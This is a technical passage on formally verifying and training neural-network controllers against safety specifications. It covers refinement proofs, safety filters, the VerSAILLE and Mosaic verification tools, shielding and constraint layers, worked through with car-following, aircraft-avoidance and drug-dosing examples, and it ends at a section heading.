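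If F(p, v, x) lies in E(p, v) for every number x and every state with p > v²/10, then C refines S for any function N.

The proof works backwards through the program:

1. By the theorem on specification statements, it is enough to show that p > v²/10 implies wp(C, a ∈ E(p, v)), and that C changes nothing except a. The variable n is local, so it does not count as a change.
2. The filter's assignment turns the condition a ∈ E(p, v) into F(p, v, n) ∈ E(p, v).
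3. The network's assignment turns this into F(p, v, N(p, v)) ∈ E(p, v).
4. The condition in step 3 is the assumption about F with x = N(p, v), so it holds in every state with p > v²/10. Neither assignment changes p or v, which completes the proof.

The simplest such filter passes n if it lies in E(p, v) and otherwise brakes fully. An engineer can use the laws to derive it from S by splitting into cases and introducing one assignment in each. So the method applies to the filter, while the network can be produced by any method. *Security Policy Enforcement Through Refinement Process* (Stouls and Potet, 2010) similarly uses Event-B to derive a monitor for computer networks from a list of authorised actions.

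The theorem assumes that N returns a number, but an invalid calculation may produce the special value "not a number", for which comparisons such as "less than" are false. A filter that passes n only if every test succeeds would then brake, but one that brakes only if some test detects a violation would send the invalid value to the actuators.

#### From one action to a whole drive

The envelope's inequality is itself a weakest precondition. If the car holds acceleration a for one cycle, its motion is equivalent to the assignment

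p, v := p − vT − aT²/2, v + aT.

Substituting these values into the invariant p > v²/10 gives the inequality that defines the envelope, so "S; move" preserves the invariant. By monotonicity, "C; move" preserves it too.

A control loop never terminates, so its weakest precondition is false for every postcondition R, and any program would refine it under the definition. The argument therefore covers any finite number of cycles by induction, which is enough for a safety property.

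#### What the result assumes and leaves open

Like any enforcer, the filter needs a correct model, an accurate measurement of the state and enough time to act. The proof does not cover timing, because a weakest precondition requires a program to finish but sets no deadline. A filter that takes a minute satisfies the theorem as well as one that takes a millisecond.

Such premises form the assumption of a contract, and "the gap stays positive" is its guarantee. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) used the proof assistant Coq to check a theory of such pairs in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*. One contract refines another if its assumption is looser and its guarantee at least as strong. Any component that implements the first contract can replace one that implements the second. If a contract's assumption fails, any behaviour satisfies the contract, including a crash.

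A controller proved safe behind a car that holds its speed or accelerates would have a looser assumption than C's, provided it accepts the same starting gaps. The envelope of Prebet and colleagues allows the front car to brake hard but needs a longer starting gap. Its assumption is looser than C's about the front car's behavior but stricter about the gap, so neither contract refines the other.

The theorem also doesn't cover goals that S leaves out, such as progress or comfort. For example, a network might never change its acceleration by more than 2.5 m/s² between cycles, but the filter can still replace an acceleration of +2 m/s² with −5 m/s². The filtered controller therefore refines the envelope but no longer guarantees a smooth ride.

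### Test accuracy and probabilistic refinement

To refine S, a network must choose a permitted acceleration in every state that satisfies the invariant, so a single failed test in such a state disproves refinement. A network that chooses a permitted acceleration in 99.9% of tests therefore does not refine S. It does refine a weaker specification whose precondition includes only the states where the network's acceleration is permitted, but something else must then keep the car in those states.

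The car makes 7,200 decisions an hour, so even a 0.1% error rate would mean about seven wrong decisions an hour. Not every wrong decision causes a crash, and the error rate on the road may differ from the rate in the tests.

Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan extended the calculus to programs that make random choices. In their version, wp(P, R) is the lowest probability that P finishes with R true, over all the choices P leaves open. The programmer can also replace R with any non-negative quantity, and wp then gives the lowest expected value of that quantity. Q refines P if wp is at least as high for Q as for P, for every such quantity and every starting state.

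Suppose each braking command has a 0.1% chance of getting lost, in which case the car holds its speed for that cycle. At p = 10.5 and v = 10, the car needs four cycles of full braking to stop and has half a metre to spare. Losing any of the four commands adds at least 1.25 m to the stopping distance, so the car avoids a collision only if all four arrive, which has probability 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%. Monotonicity still holds, so an engineer can replace the brake with a more reliable one and keep at least this guarantee.

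Even under this theory, the network's test score does not show that it refines the specification. Consider the specification "with probability 99.9% obey S, and otherwise do anything". A program refines it only if it has at least a 99.9% chance of choosing a permitted action in each state that satisfies the invariant. An ordinary network always gives the same output for the same input, so its chance in any given state is either 100% or zero. The test score is an average over states, so it can be high even if the chance is zero in some of them.

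To use such an average, the engineer must include the choice of state in the program, as in "draw a state at random, then run the network". If the network's true accuracy on states drawn this way is 99.9%, the combined program chooses a permitted action with that probability. However, a score of 999 out of 1,000 shows only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.47%. In a closed loop, the next state also depends on the network's last action, so it is not a fresh random draw.

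### Compiling a trained network

Refinement does apply when a compiler turns a trained model into machine code, because the model, with its fixed weights, serves as the specification. Absar describes how this works in MLIR, a framework for building compilers that translate a program through several intermediate languages.

One of these languages has a single operation for multiplying two matrices. The operation determines the product but not the order of the calculations or the layout of the data in memory. The compiler chooses these one at a time. It can divide the multiplication into loops over small blocks without deciding where to store the numbers, or assign memory without changing the loops. Later steps choose instructions that process several numbers at once, and the final step produces machine code. If every step is a refinement, the machine code refines the original operation.

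Absar compares the compiler's use of rewriting rules to a program that leaves choices open. When several rules apply to the same code, the compiler can use any of them, so each must be correct by itself.

A refinement step can fail by changing the order of additions. Some networks use an 8-bit number format that can represent only even numbers between 16 and 32. In this format, 16 + 1 rounds to 16, so (16 + 1) + 1 gives 16, while 16 + (1 + 1) gives 18. A rule that regroups the sum is not a refinement if the specification fixes the order of addition. MLIR lets programmers mark a calculation to permit regrouping, which weakens the specification to allow either result.

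Absar notes that MLIR has the structure of the refinement calculus without its proofs. The reasons each step is correct are in the compiler's C++ code and tests, and the compiler produces no proof that a checker could examine.

A filter that accepts any number as input protects the car even if compilation changes the network's output, because the theorem holds for every function N. The compiled filter must still be correct. A proof about the network itself would also have to cover the arithmetic the machine performs, because different rounding could move an acceleration across the envelope's boundary.

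## Proving that a trained network refines a specification

A filter makes a controller refine its envelope whatever network it contains, but the filter has to run in every cycle. If an engineer can prove that the network alone always chooses a permitted action, the filter has nothing to correct. Teuber and colleagues developed VerSAILLE, a method for such proofs that uses a theorem prover for the car's motion and a network verifier for the network. A network verifier is a program that proves statements about a network's outputs for whole ranges of inputs.

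### From an envelope to a query about the network

VerSAILLE has four steps:

1. An engineer proves in differential dynamic logic that the envelope is safe. For the car, the formula states that if the invariant holds at the start and the controller follows the envelope, the gap stays positive for any number of cycles.
2. ModelPlex derives the controller monitor's formula from the envelope.
3. A network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's output violates the monitor's formula.
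4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, a theorem guarantees that the formula from step 1 remains true with the network in place of the envelope.

The verifier only has to check single decisions, because the first proof covers the motion between them. That proof doesn't depend on the network, so engineers can reuse it each time they retrain.

A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it computes

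N(p, v) = −5 + max(0, p − 2v) − max(0, p − 2v − 7).

The network uses the function max(0, x), called a ReLU, which makes its output piecewise linear with three pieces. The car brakes fully when the gap is at most 2v and accelerates at +2 when the gap is at least 2v + 7. In between, its acceleration is p − 2v − 5. The table compares four of its decisions with the envelope for T = 0.5 s.

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Network's acceleration (m/s²) | Gap the envelope requires (m) | Permitted? |
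|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | −5 | 10.00 | yes |
| 24 | 10 | −1 | 13.90 | yes |
| 44 | 20 | −1 | 47.90 | no |
| 55 | 20 | +2 | 54.35 | yes |

At 10 m/s, the network is more cautious than necessary. At 20 m/s, it either brakes too gently or accelerates at every gap between 40 m and 54.35 m. A verifier would return one of these states as a counterexample, but it would find none at speeds below about 16.9 m/s.

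Making the network brake fully at gaps up to 2v + 8, instead of 2v, fixes the fault. Replacing p − 2v with p − 2v − 8 in both terms makes the network output a permitted acceleration in every state that satisfies the invariant, for closing speeds up to 20 m/s. Whenever the network does not brake fully, the gap exceeds the required distance by at least 0.65 m.

### The mirror program

The fourth step requires expressing the network in the logic. Teuber and colleagues do this with a short program they call a nondeterministic mirror. For the car, the mirror picks an arbitrary number a⁺, discards the run unless a⁺ = N(p, v), and then sets a to a⁺. In every remaining run, the car applies the network's output.

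The proof then uses the same induction as for a filtered network, with the verifier's result in place of the filter. If the invariant holds at the start of a cycle, the envelope allows the network's acceleration, so by the first proof the invariant also holds at the end of the cycle.

Every run of the loop with the network is thus also a run of the loop with the envelope. That is, the network refines the envelope in all states that satisfy the invariant. The mirror appears only in the general theorem, so nobody has to load thousands of weights into a theorem prover.

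The theorem covers many types of network, including those with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. When the network uses ReLU activations and the monitor is written in polynomial arithmetic, an algorithm can in principle always answer the query.

#### Leaving the verified range

Engineers usually restrict the query to the range of inputs on which they trained the network. The theorem then covers only drives that stay within this range. For example, the proof for the corrected two-neuron network stops at a closing speed of 20 m/s. The table starts at that speed with a gap of 100 m.

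| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Network's acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 | 20 | 40.0 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 89.75 | 21 | 44.1 | +2 |
| 1.0 | 79.00 | 22 | 48.4 | +2 |
| 1.5 | 67.75 | 23 | 52.9 | +2 |
| 2.0 | 56.00 | 24 | 57.6 | −5 |

The first decision is safe according to the envelope, but it takes the car out of the verified range. Two seconds later, the network applies full braking, but the car still hits the one ahead. To prevent this, an engineer could add the condition v + aT ≤ 20 to the query. The verifier would then report the first decision as a counterexample.

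### How Mosaic handles nonlinear queries

The car's query contains squares and products of variables, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. They also require a fixed format, with one set of conditions on the inputs and a list of forbidden outputs. Mosaic, the second part of Teuber and colleagues' work, translates queries into this format.

It first encloses each nonlinear term between straight lines. For closing speeds from 10 to 12 m/s, for example, the braking distance v²/10 lies between 2.2v − 12.1 and 2.2v − 12. These two lines are 10 cm apart, but bounding a wider range of speeds as tightly takes more line segments.

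Mosaic then divides the inputs into tiles and collects all the forbidden outputs for each tile into one query. If three tiles have seven forbidden regions among them, Mosaic produces three queries, and the verifier traces each tile through the network once. A simpler translation would produce seven queries, and the verifier would have to trace some tiles several times.

The straight lines can cause false alarms. At p = 9.95 and v = 10, the true braking distance is 10 m, so the state lies outside the invariant and the query should exclude it. But the lower line gives only 9.9 m, less than the gap, so the query includes the state. No acceleration is permitted there, so the verifier reports a counterexample whatever the network does.

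To remove such cases, Mosaic uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in the region around any counterexample. In the middle piece of the original two-neuron network, the acceleration is p − 2v − 5. Substituting this into the exact inequality leaves only p and v as unknowns, and an SMT solver can decide whether a real counterexample exists. A network with thousands of neurons would still leave only two unknowns per region, although it could have far more regions.

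Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic reports a network as unsafe exactly when a real counterexample exists in the given range. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. Their tool N³V, which implements Mosaic for ReLU networks, is much faster than this bound in practice. For one aircraft query, Mosaic reduced up to 39 trillion logically possible combinations of conditions to about 19,000 queries.

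### Three case studies

#### Following a car

Teuber and colleagues trained two car-following networks, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four. Each analysis took between 47 seconds and 5 minutes, depending on the network and on how closely the lines followed the curves. With the coarsest lines, N³V found all the unsafe regions of the larger network in 87 seconds and discarded 1,889 false alarms. Of six general-purpose solvers given the same query, four ran out of memory or exceeded a 12-hour limit, and two stopped without an answer.

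After further training on the unsafe regions, the larger network was safe except at gaps of at most 0.08 with a closing speed below about 2. A backup controller that brakes could handle this exception. With the same setting, N³V took 124 seconds to prove the network safe in all other states with gaps of up to 100.

#### Avoiding other aircraft

The second study used existing networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The networks have six layers of 45 neurons, and their advice depends partly on their previous advice. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope for this task. N³V checked the networks against that envelope for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level.

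| Previous advice | Result | Time (hours) | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
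| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The times for the unsafe cases include finding every region. The first counterexample in each case took between 2 and 83 minutes to find. In one counterexample, the network had issued a climb advisory to the pilot and then reversed it, which led to a near collision 6 seconds later.

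The proof for "do not climb" depended on removing false alarms, since the linear approximation alone would have left it undecided. Both positive results are narrow because they leave out the advice "clear of conflict", and when the other aircraft was also climbing or descending, N³V found counterexamples in these two cases too.

#### Steering an airship

The third network was the airship controller that flew 30,000 test steps without a crash. Teuber and colleagues adapted an existing safety proof that models the wind as an opponent. N³V took 4.1 hours to map all the potentially unsafe regions and confirmed counterexamples in 72 of them. The solver had only 4 seconds per region, so some of the unconfirmed regions may be false alarms.

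### Why reachability analysis stops after a bounded time

Reachability analysis verifies the closed loop without a separate envelope. A tool starts with a set of initial states. It computes a set containing every possible network output for those states, then a set containing every state the system could reach by the next decision. It repeats this for each cycle. If no set of reachable states contains a collision, the system is safe for the time covered.

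Each set must include all reachable states but usually includes others too, and these extra states accumulate. Suppose a network brakes at half the closing speed, so that a = −v/2, and the closing speed starts between 9 and 10 m/s. Half a second later, the true range is 6.75 to 7.5 m/s. A crude tool that stores only the range of each quantity would get 6.5 to 7.75 m/s, because it would allow combinations that the network never produces, such as the highest speed with the weakest braking.

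The true range shrinks by a quarter in each cycle, while the computed range grows by a quarter. After ten cycles, or 5 seconds, the true speeds differ by at most 0.06 m/s, but the computed range is 9.3 m/s wide. Real tools track such dependencies much better, but they still add some error in every cycle. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that the accumulated error limits guarantees to seconds at most in practice, far too short for a flight of several hours.

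Teuber and colleagues tried four reachability tools on the car-following problem, using 0.009% of the states that N³V had covered. One tool, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. The other three reached no conclusion in any configuration tried.

They also tried to obtain an unlimited guarantee by using NNV to prove that no cycle leads out of the invariant. NNV cannot represent the invariant's curved boundary, so they had to leave out the states closest to it. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" the original car-following network for gaps between 2 and 3, even though this network is unsafe. This happened because unsafe decisions are most common in the states they had left out.

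The comparison comes from VerSAILLE's own developers, including Mitsch, and uses a problem that suits their method. A reachability tool needs only a model of the system and a set of starting states. VerSAILLE also needs a proved envelope, which may not exist for a new kind of vehicle. For a short manoeuvre with a fixed end, such as docking, an engineer may need only a bounded guarantee.

### Joining both proofs in a theorem prover

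In VerSAILLE, the theorem prover and the network verifier work separately, and a person has to check that both refer to the same property. A sign error in copying the formula could invalidate the combined result. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) automates this connection with a specification language called Vehicle.

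The proof has two parts. Let ψ be a property of the network and Φ the safety property of the whole system. A network verifier proves that the trained network satisfies ψ. An engineer uses a theorem prover to prove that the system satisfies Φ when the network is replaced by any function that satisfies ψ. For the car, ψ would be that the monitor's formula holds in all states that satisfy the invariant, and Φ would be "the cars never touch".

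The engineer writes ψ once. Vehicle translates it into a training objective, into queries for the network verifier Marabou, and into definitions for the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Some provers distinguish between a condition that a program can evaluate and a statement that needs a proof. "This number is at most zero" can be either, while "the network is safe for every input" has to be a statement. Vehicle works out which version each part of the specification needs, so its users don't have to know the difference.

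#### What the combined proof trusts

Vehicle represents the network in the theorem prover as a function with unknown contents, rather than translating the network itself, and states the verified property ψ as an axiom or an assumption about that function. Earlier attempts to represent whole networks inside theorem provers supported only three types of operation and became slow as the networks grew.

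The final theorem therefore depends on Vehicle's compiler and on Marabou, and a bug in either could introduce a false axiom. For Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file with the verification result. If someone later replaces the network, the prover can detect that the result no longer applies. Daggitt and colleagues hope to have network verifiers output proofs that a theorem prover can check, which would reduce the trust required.

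#### A car in a crosswind and a drug dispenser

Their first example is a car that has to stay on a straight road in a changing crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. If x is the current sensor reading and y the previous one, the network must satisfy

|N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. With readings of 1 and 0.5, for example, the network may change the car's sideways velocity by any amount between −2.75 and −0.25. Daggitt and colleagues proved in all four theorem provers that a car with such a network never leaves the road.

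The second example is a simulated device that gives doses of the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. The drug's concentration in the blood must never exceed a safe limit. The network receives this concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons.

The drug's concentration rises after each dose, reaches a peak and then decays. Daggitt and colleagues require the interval between doses to be at least as long as the time to the peak. When a new dose is due, the contributions of all earlier doses are then already falling. It is therefore enough for the network to satisfy

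current concentration + peak contribution of the new dose ≤ safe limit.

By induction, the concentration stays below the limit after any number of doses. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and covers the continuous change in concentration between doses. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that such a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely.

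The proof covers only overdoses. A network that always outputs a dose of zero would satisfy the same specification, so the treatment's effectiveness still depends on training and has to be checked in clinical tests. The proof's model also simplifies the body considerably by treating it as a single volume of blood.

The formula for the peak contains exponential functions, but they are fixed numbers for given absorption and elimination rates. The team replaced them with upper and lower bounds, which made the network's property linear. The car-following envelope does not simplify in this way. Vehicle can express nonlinear properties, but the verifiers that could prove them do not yet support the standard format Vehicle needs, so Daggitt and colleagues left such problems for later.

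### Enforcing only where the proof failed

A verifier that finds counterexamples is still useful if it also proves the network correct elsewhere. Mitsch suggests using the counterexamples to retrain the network, to divide the input ranges further and try again, or to put a safeguard around the regions where the network is known to be wrong.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, develop the last of these ideas. They trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks, Particle World and Mapless Navigation. The five best agents for Particle World had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe decisions in all of them. A shield prevented every collision, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as long to compute, even though the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

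The method runs the shield only where it may be needed. Before deployment, a fast sampling program divides the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions with known unsafe decisions. Marabou then checks each probably safe region, and any that fails joins the unsafe ones. Particle World had about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, so a clustering program merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions still cover every unsafe input, though they may also include some safe ones. While the agent runs, the method looks up whether the current input lies in one of these regions and calls the shield only if it does.

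| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps in which the shield ran | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Computing time with the shield always on, relative to no shield | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Computing time with the guided shield, relative to no shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Saving | 41–65% | 21–71% |

For Particle World, verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors. For Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped verification to save time and relied on the sampling program. The largest saving, 71%, therefore comes with only a probabilistic guarantee.

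The time saved also depends on how long the shield takes to run. Corsi and colleagues gave their shield 1,000 temporal formulas to enforce. The car's filter evaluates a single inequality, which may take no longer than looking up the region. With the original two-neuron network, an engineer could switch the filter off at closing speeds below 16.9 m/s, but this would save almost no time.

The verifier must check the regions against a condition that accounts for later steps, such as the envelope's inequality, to avoid the one-step mistake.

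### Present limits

#### Network size and number of inputs

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 neurons. They report that other methods covering unlimited time had reached about 30 neurons in similar settings. Some verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but only for small changes to one input, for instance to prove that slight noise does not change how a network classifies an image. A proof about a controller has to cover every state that satisfies the invariant.

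The number of inputs matters as much as the number of neurons. The car-following network has two inputs, the aircraft study varied three quantities, and the drug dispenser's network has five inputs. A network that steers from a camera image has thousands of inputs. Dividing each of two inputs into 100 intervals gives 10,000 tiles, and dividing each of five gives 10 billion.

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that tests network verifiers on standard problems and hardware. It aims to compare objectively how well the tools scale and how fast they are (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

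These problems concern only the network, not the system it controls. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for closed loops, which Sasaki and colleagues describe in their 2026 report as complementary to VNN-COMP. A verifier that does well in VNN-COMP can make VerSAILLE faster, because Mosaic can use any suitable verifier, but a good result there does not show that any controller is safe in a closed loop.

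#### Nonlinear dynamics

In VerSAILLE, the difficult reasoning about the equations of motion is done in the proof of the envelope. For systems with no known envelope, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training a second network as a certificate, such as a barrier function, and then using an SMT solver to check the certificate against the full model.

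Abate notes that nonlinear equations, random disturbances and switching between modes remain difficult for both mathematical analysis and computation. When Teuber and colleagues reviewed such methods in 2024, the verified continuous-time examples used only single-layer linear controllers. Teuber and colleagues suggest that Mosaic could check the certificates in place of general-purpose solvers.

#### Real and floating-point arithmetic

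The proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every calculation. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding error in a gap of around 50 m is at most a few thousandths of a millimetre, far less than the corrected two-neuron network's margin of 0.65 m. Rounding could matter more in a network with many layers, where errors can grow, or when a decision lies much closer to the envelope's boundary.

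Low-precision formats are a greater risk. The 8-bit format that rounds numbers between 16 and 32 to even values rounds numbers between 32 and 64 to multiples of 4. At a gap of 54.1 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the corrected network accelerates at 1.1 m/s² in exact arithmetic, which is permitted because it needs a gap of only 52.4 m. In the 8-bit format, the gap rounds to 56 m and the network accelerates at 2 m/s², which needs a gap of 54.35 m. The actual gap is smaller than that, so the computer applies an unsafe acceleration that the proof had ruled out.

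An engineer can guard against this by bounding the total rounding error and proving the property with a margin at least that large. Otherwise, a filter that checks the computed acceleration in reliable arithmetic is still needed despite the proof. The model monitor is needed either way, because no proof about the network can establish that the car ahead will keep its speed.

Teuber and colleagues think the main obstacle to further case studies is that few existing neural controllers are safe for unlimited time, so a verifier mostly finds counterexamples.

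## Training a network to meet a specification

Developers whose networks keep failing verification can make the specification part of training. The weakest methods only penalise violations. Others build the specification into the network or retrain the network until a verifier finds no more faults.

### Penalties computed from a formula

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing its weights in the direction that reduces a number called the loss. A yes-or-no specification gives no such direction, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the answer the same. A differentiable logic therefore translates the specification into a loss that measures how badly the network violates it. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach.

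| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| s ≤ t | max(s − t, 0) |
| s ≠ t | a fixed penalty if s = t, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

"DL2: Training and Querying Neural Networks with Logic" translates a logical formula into a training loss and proves that the loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. It rewrites s < t as "s ≤ t and s ≠ t".

For the car in the running example, let R(v, a) = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/10 be the gap that the envelope requires. Leaving out the penalty for exact equality, the loss for one decision is

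max(R(v, a) − p, 0) + max(−5 − a, 0) + max(a − 2, 0).

At p = 16 and v = 10, an acceleration of +2 needs a gap of 17.35 m, so its loss is 1.35. Lowering the acceleration reduces the loss, which reaches zero at an acceleration of about +0.87.

The rule only has to hold in states that satisfy the invariant, and adding this condition has an unwelcome effect. "If the invariant holds, the envelope permits a" means the same as "the invariant fails or the envelope permits a". For accelerations between −5 and +2, the loss is therefore the product

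max(p − v²/10, 0) × max(R(v, a) − p, 0).

At v = 10 and a = +2, this gives 6 × 1.35 = 8.1 for a gap of 16 m, but only 0.1 × 7.25 = 0.725 for a gap of 10.1 m. The car with the smaller gap has to brake immediately, yet its loss is less than a tenth of the other's. An engineer can avoid this by drawing training states only from the invariant and dropping the first factor. Similarly, when Fischer and colleagues search for violations and a condition confines the inputs to a simple convex set, they restrict the search to that set and leave the condition out of the loss.

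#### Why a low loss proves nothing

Suppose an engineer tests two networks on 1,000 states. The first chooses +2 at p = 16 and v = 10 and a permitted acceleration in every other state, so its average loss is 0.00135. The second falls 1 mm short of the required gap in every state, so its average loss is 0.001. The second network has the lower loss even though it violates the specification in all 1,000 states and the first violates it in only one.

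Even a loss of zero guarantees the specification only at the sampled states. The original two-neuron network from the previous section has zero loss on any training set whose closing speeds are all at most 16 m/s, but its loss is 3.9 at a gap of 44 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, add that the zero-loss theorem is of little practical use because the loss never reaches exactly zero.

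Training can also apply the specification to inputs outside the training set. *DL2* includes an adversary that searches near each training example for an input that violates the formula, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights for that input. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) likewise requires a constraint to hold both at an input and close to it. The adversary's gradient-based search may miss a violation, so finding none does not prove the network safe.

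Capucci and colleagues cite a study in which a low loss did not reliably lead to good results with verifiers such as Marabou for any of the most popular differentiable logics. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls logical losses the weakest form of property-based training. Certified training gives stronger guarantees but can express fewer properties.

One kind of certified training calculates bounds on the network's output over a range of inputs and trains on the worst case within those bounds. For example, the corrected two-neuron network brakes fully at gaps up to 2v + 8. For gaps of 44 to 45 m and closing speeds of 19 to 20 m/s, p − 2v is at most 7, so the network always brakes fully and needs at most 40 m, which is less than the smallest gap. This calculation proves that every state in the range is safe, which testing sampled states could not do,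 however many were tested.

#### Gradients over a whole trace

Temporal formulas cause another problem because the training signal has to reach every step of the trace. *Backward through Time, Algebraically* (Kogkalidis, 2026) compares ways of turning temporal logic into differentiable calculations. Many of them give each condition a truth value between 0 and 1 and calculate "always" by repeatedly applying "and". The table shows the result when a condition has the value 0.9 at each of 50 steps, or 25 seconds of driving.

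| Rule for "x and y" | Value of "always" | Effect of a small change at one step |
|---|---|---|
| min(x, y) | 0.9 | passes through one step only, none through the others |
| max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | none |
| xy | 0.005 | about 0.6% of the change |

Kogkalidis calls these effects selection, saturation and decay. By a known theorem, every continuous "and" of this kind (a continuous t-norm) is built from these three types, so another formula of the same kind will not remove the problem.

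The robustness score described earlier also takes a minimum. For the car that holds its speed and then brakes, the smallest gap is the 1 m at the end, so only that moment contributes directly to the gradient. Training can still change earlier actions if it passes the gradient back through the equations of motion.

Capucci and colleagues replace the minimum by a softer operation,

(x⁻ᵏ + y⁻ᵏ)^(−1/k), with k > 0.

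For x = 1 and y = 2, this gives 0.67 with k = 1 and 0.98 with k = 4, approaching the minimum of 1 as k grows. Increasing either input increases the result, so both receive a training signal. For formulas without quantifiers, they prove that the loss corresponds exactly to a degree of satisfaction. A low loss therefore means that the formula is satisfied to a high degree, but it does not prove that the formula is true. The car's rule also has to hold "for every state", which requires a quantifier.

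### Constraints built into the network

A constraint layer is a final layer that converts any output of the earlier layers into a permitted output. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes such layers as satisfying constraints by design. The guarantee holds for any weights, even before training.

For the car, the earlier layers could output a number u strictly between 0 and 1. If a_max is the largest acceleration that the envelope allows, the last layer would calculate

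a = −5 + u(a_max + 5).

At p = 16 and v = 10, a_max is about 0.87, so u = 0.5 gives an acceleration of about −2.1. The layer meets the refinement theorem's condition for a filter, so the whole network refines the envelope. Nobody has to verify the other layers, but the theorem's assumptions still apply.

#### BarrierNet

BarrierNet uses a barrier-function filter, which solves a quadratic program, as the network's last layer and trains the network with that layer in place. The program's solution is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the weights affects the final command.

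With the barrier condition used earlier for the car, the layer allows an acceleration of at most 3k − 5 at p = 16 and v = 10, where k sets how early the layer intervenes. If the earlier layers propose +2 and k = 1, the layer outputs −2. A small change in the proposal then does not change the output, but raising k by 0.1 raises it by 0.3. Training can therefore adjust k, and so change when the layer intervenes, whereas the designer of an external filter usually sets k by hand.

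The layer guarantees only the condition built into it, so for a controller with a fixed cycle, that condition must still cover the whole cycle.

The original BarrierNet learns from example commands that already satisfy the safety condition and the actuator limits. Such examples are hard to obtain for complicated tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove this requirement in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*. They translate a signal temporal logic specification into barrier conditions that change over time. For instance, "the gap reaches 30 m within 10 seconds" could become a minimum gap that rises from 18 m to 30 m over that time.

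Three networks supply the values for the quadratic program. One sets the initial parameters from the starting state, another proposes commands, and a third adjusts the barrier conditions as the vehicle moves. Training raises a combined score for satisfying the specification, respecting the limits on commands and keeping the quadratic program solvable.

The poorly chosen barrier function from earlier, h = p − v, shows why the last part matters. Its condition is a ≤ k(p − v) − v. If k = 1, no available acceleration satisfies this at p = 11 and v = 10. Raising k to 5 changes the limit to −5, which full braking satisfies. At p = 10 and v = 10, however, the limit is −10 for every k. Adjusting parameters helps only if training also keeps the vehicle away from such states.

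An earlier version of Liu and colleagues' method did not account for this problem, and training often stopped because the quadratic program had no solution. In simulations, the new version satisfied specifications with a larger margin than versions with fixed parameters, even under tight limits on commands. The new version needs a model of the vehicle's motion and supports only part of signal temporal logic, leaving out "or", "until" and nested operators such as "eventually always".

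Liu and colleagues contrast using a constraint layer with training a network only to maximise robustness. A network trained that way can fail because training settles on a poor solution, or because it is run from starting states or in environments that training did not include. The constraint layer protects against both kinds of failure, as long as its quadratic program is feasible.

### Retraining on counterexamples

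If no suitable layer exists, developers can train the network, verify it by searching for counterexamples, add these to the training data and repeat. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* uses the term "continuous verification" for a cycle in which training and verification use the same formula.

One round of retraining may not be enough for the two-neuron network. A verifier finds that the network brakes too gently at p = 44 and v = 20. Retraining could correct that state by making the network brake fully at gaps up to 2v + 4 instead of 2v. But at p = 50 and v = 20, the retrained network would accelerate at +1, which requires a gap of at least 52.15 m. The network would pass verification for closing speeds up to 20 m/s only after a further change, to 2v + 8.

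The guarantee comes entirely from the last verification. Retraining may never produce a network that passes, because correcting the network's output in one state can introduce an error in another. For instance, Teuber and colleagues' larger car-following network still had a small unsafe region after further training.

#### Repairing a controller and its certificate

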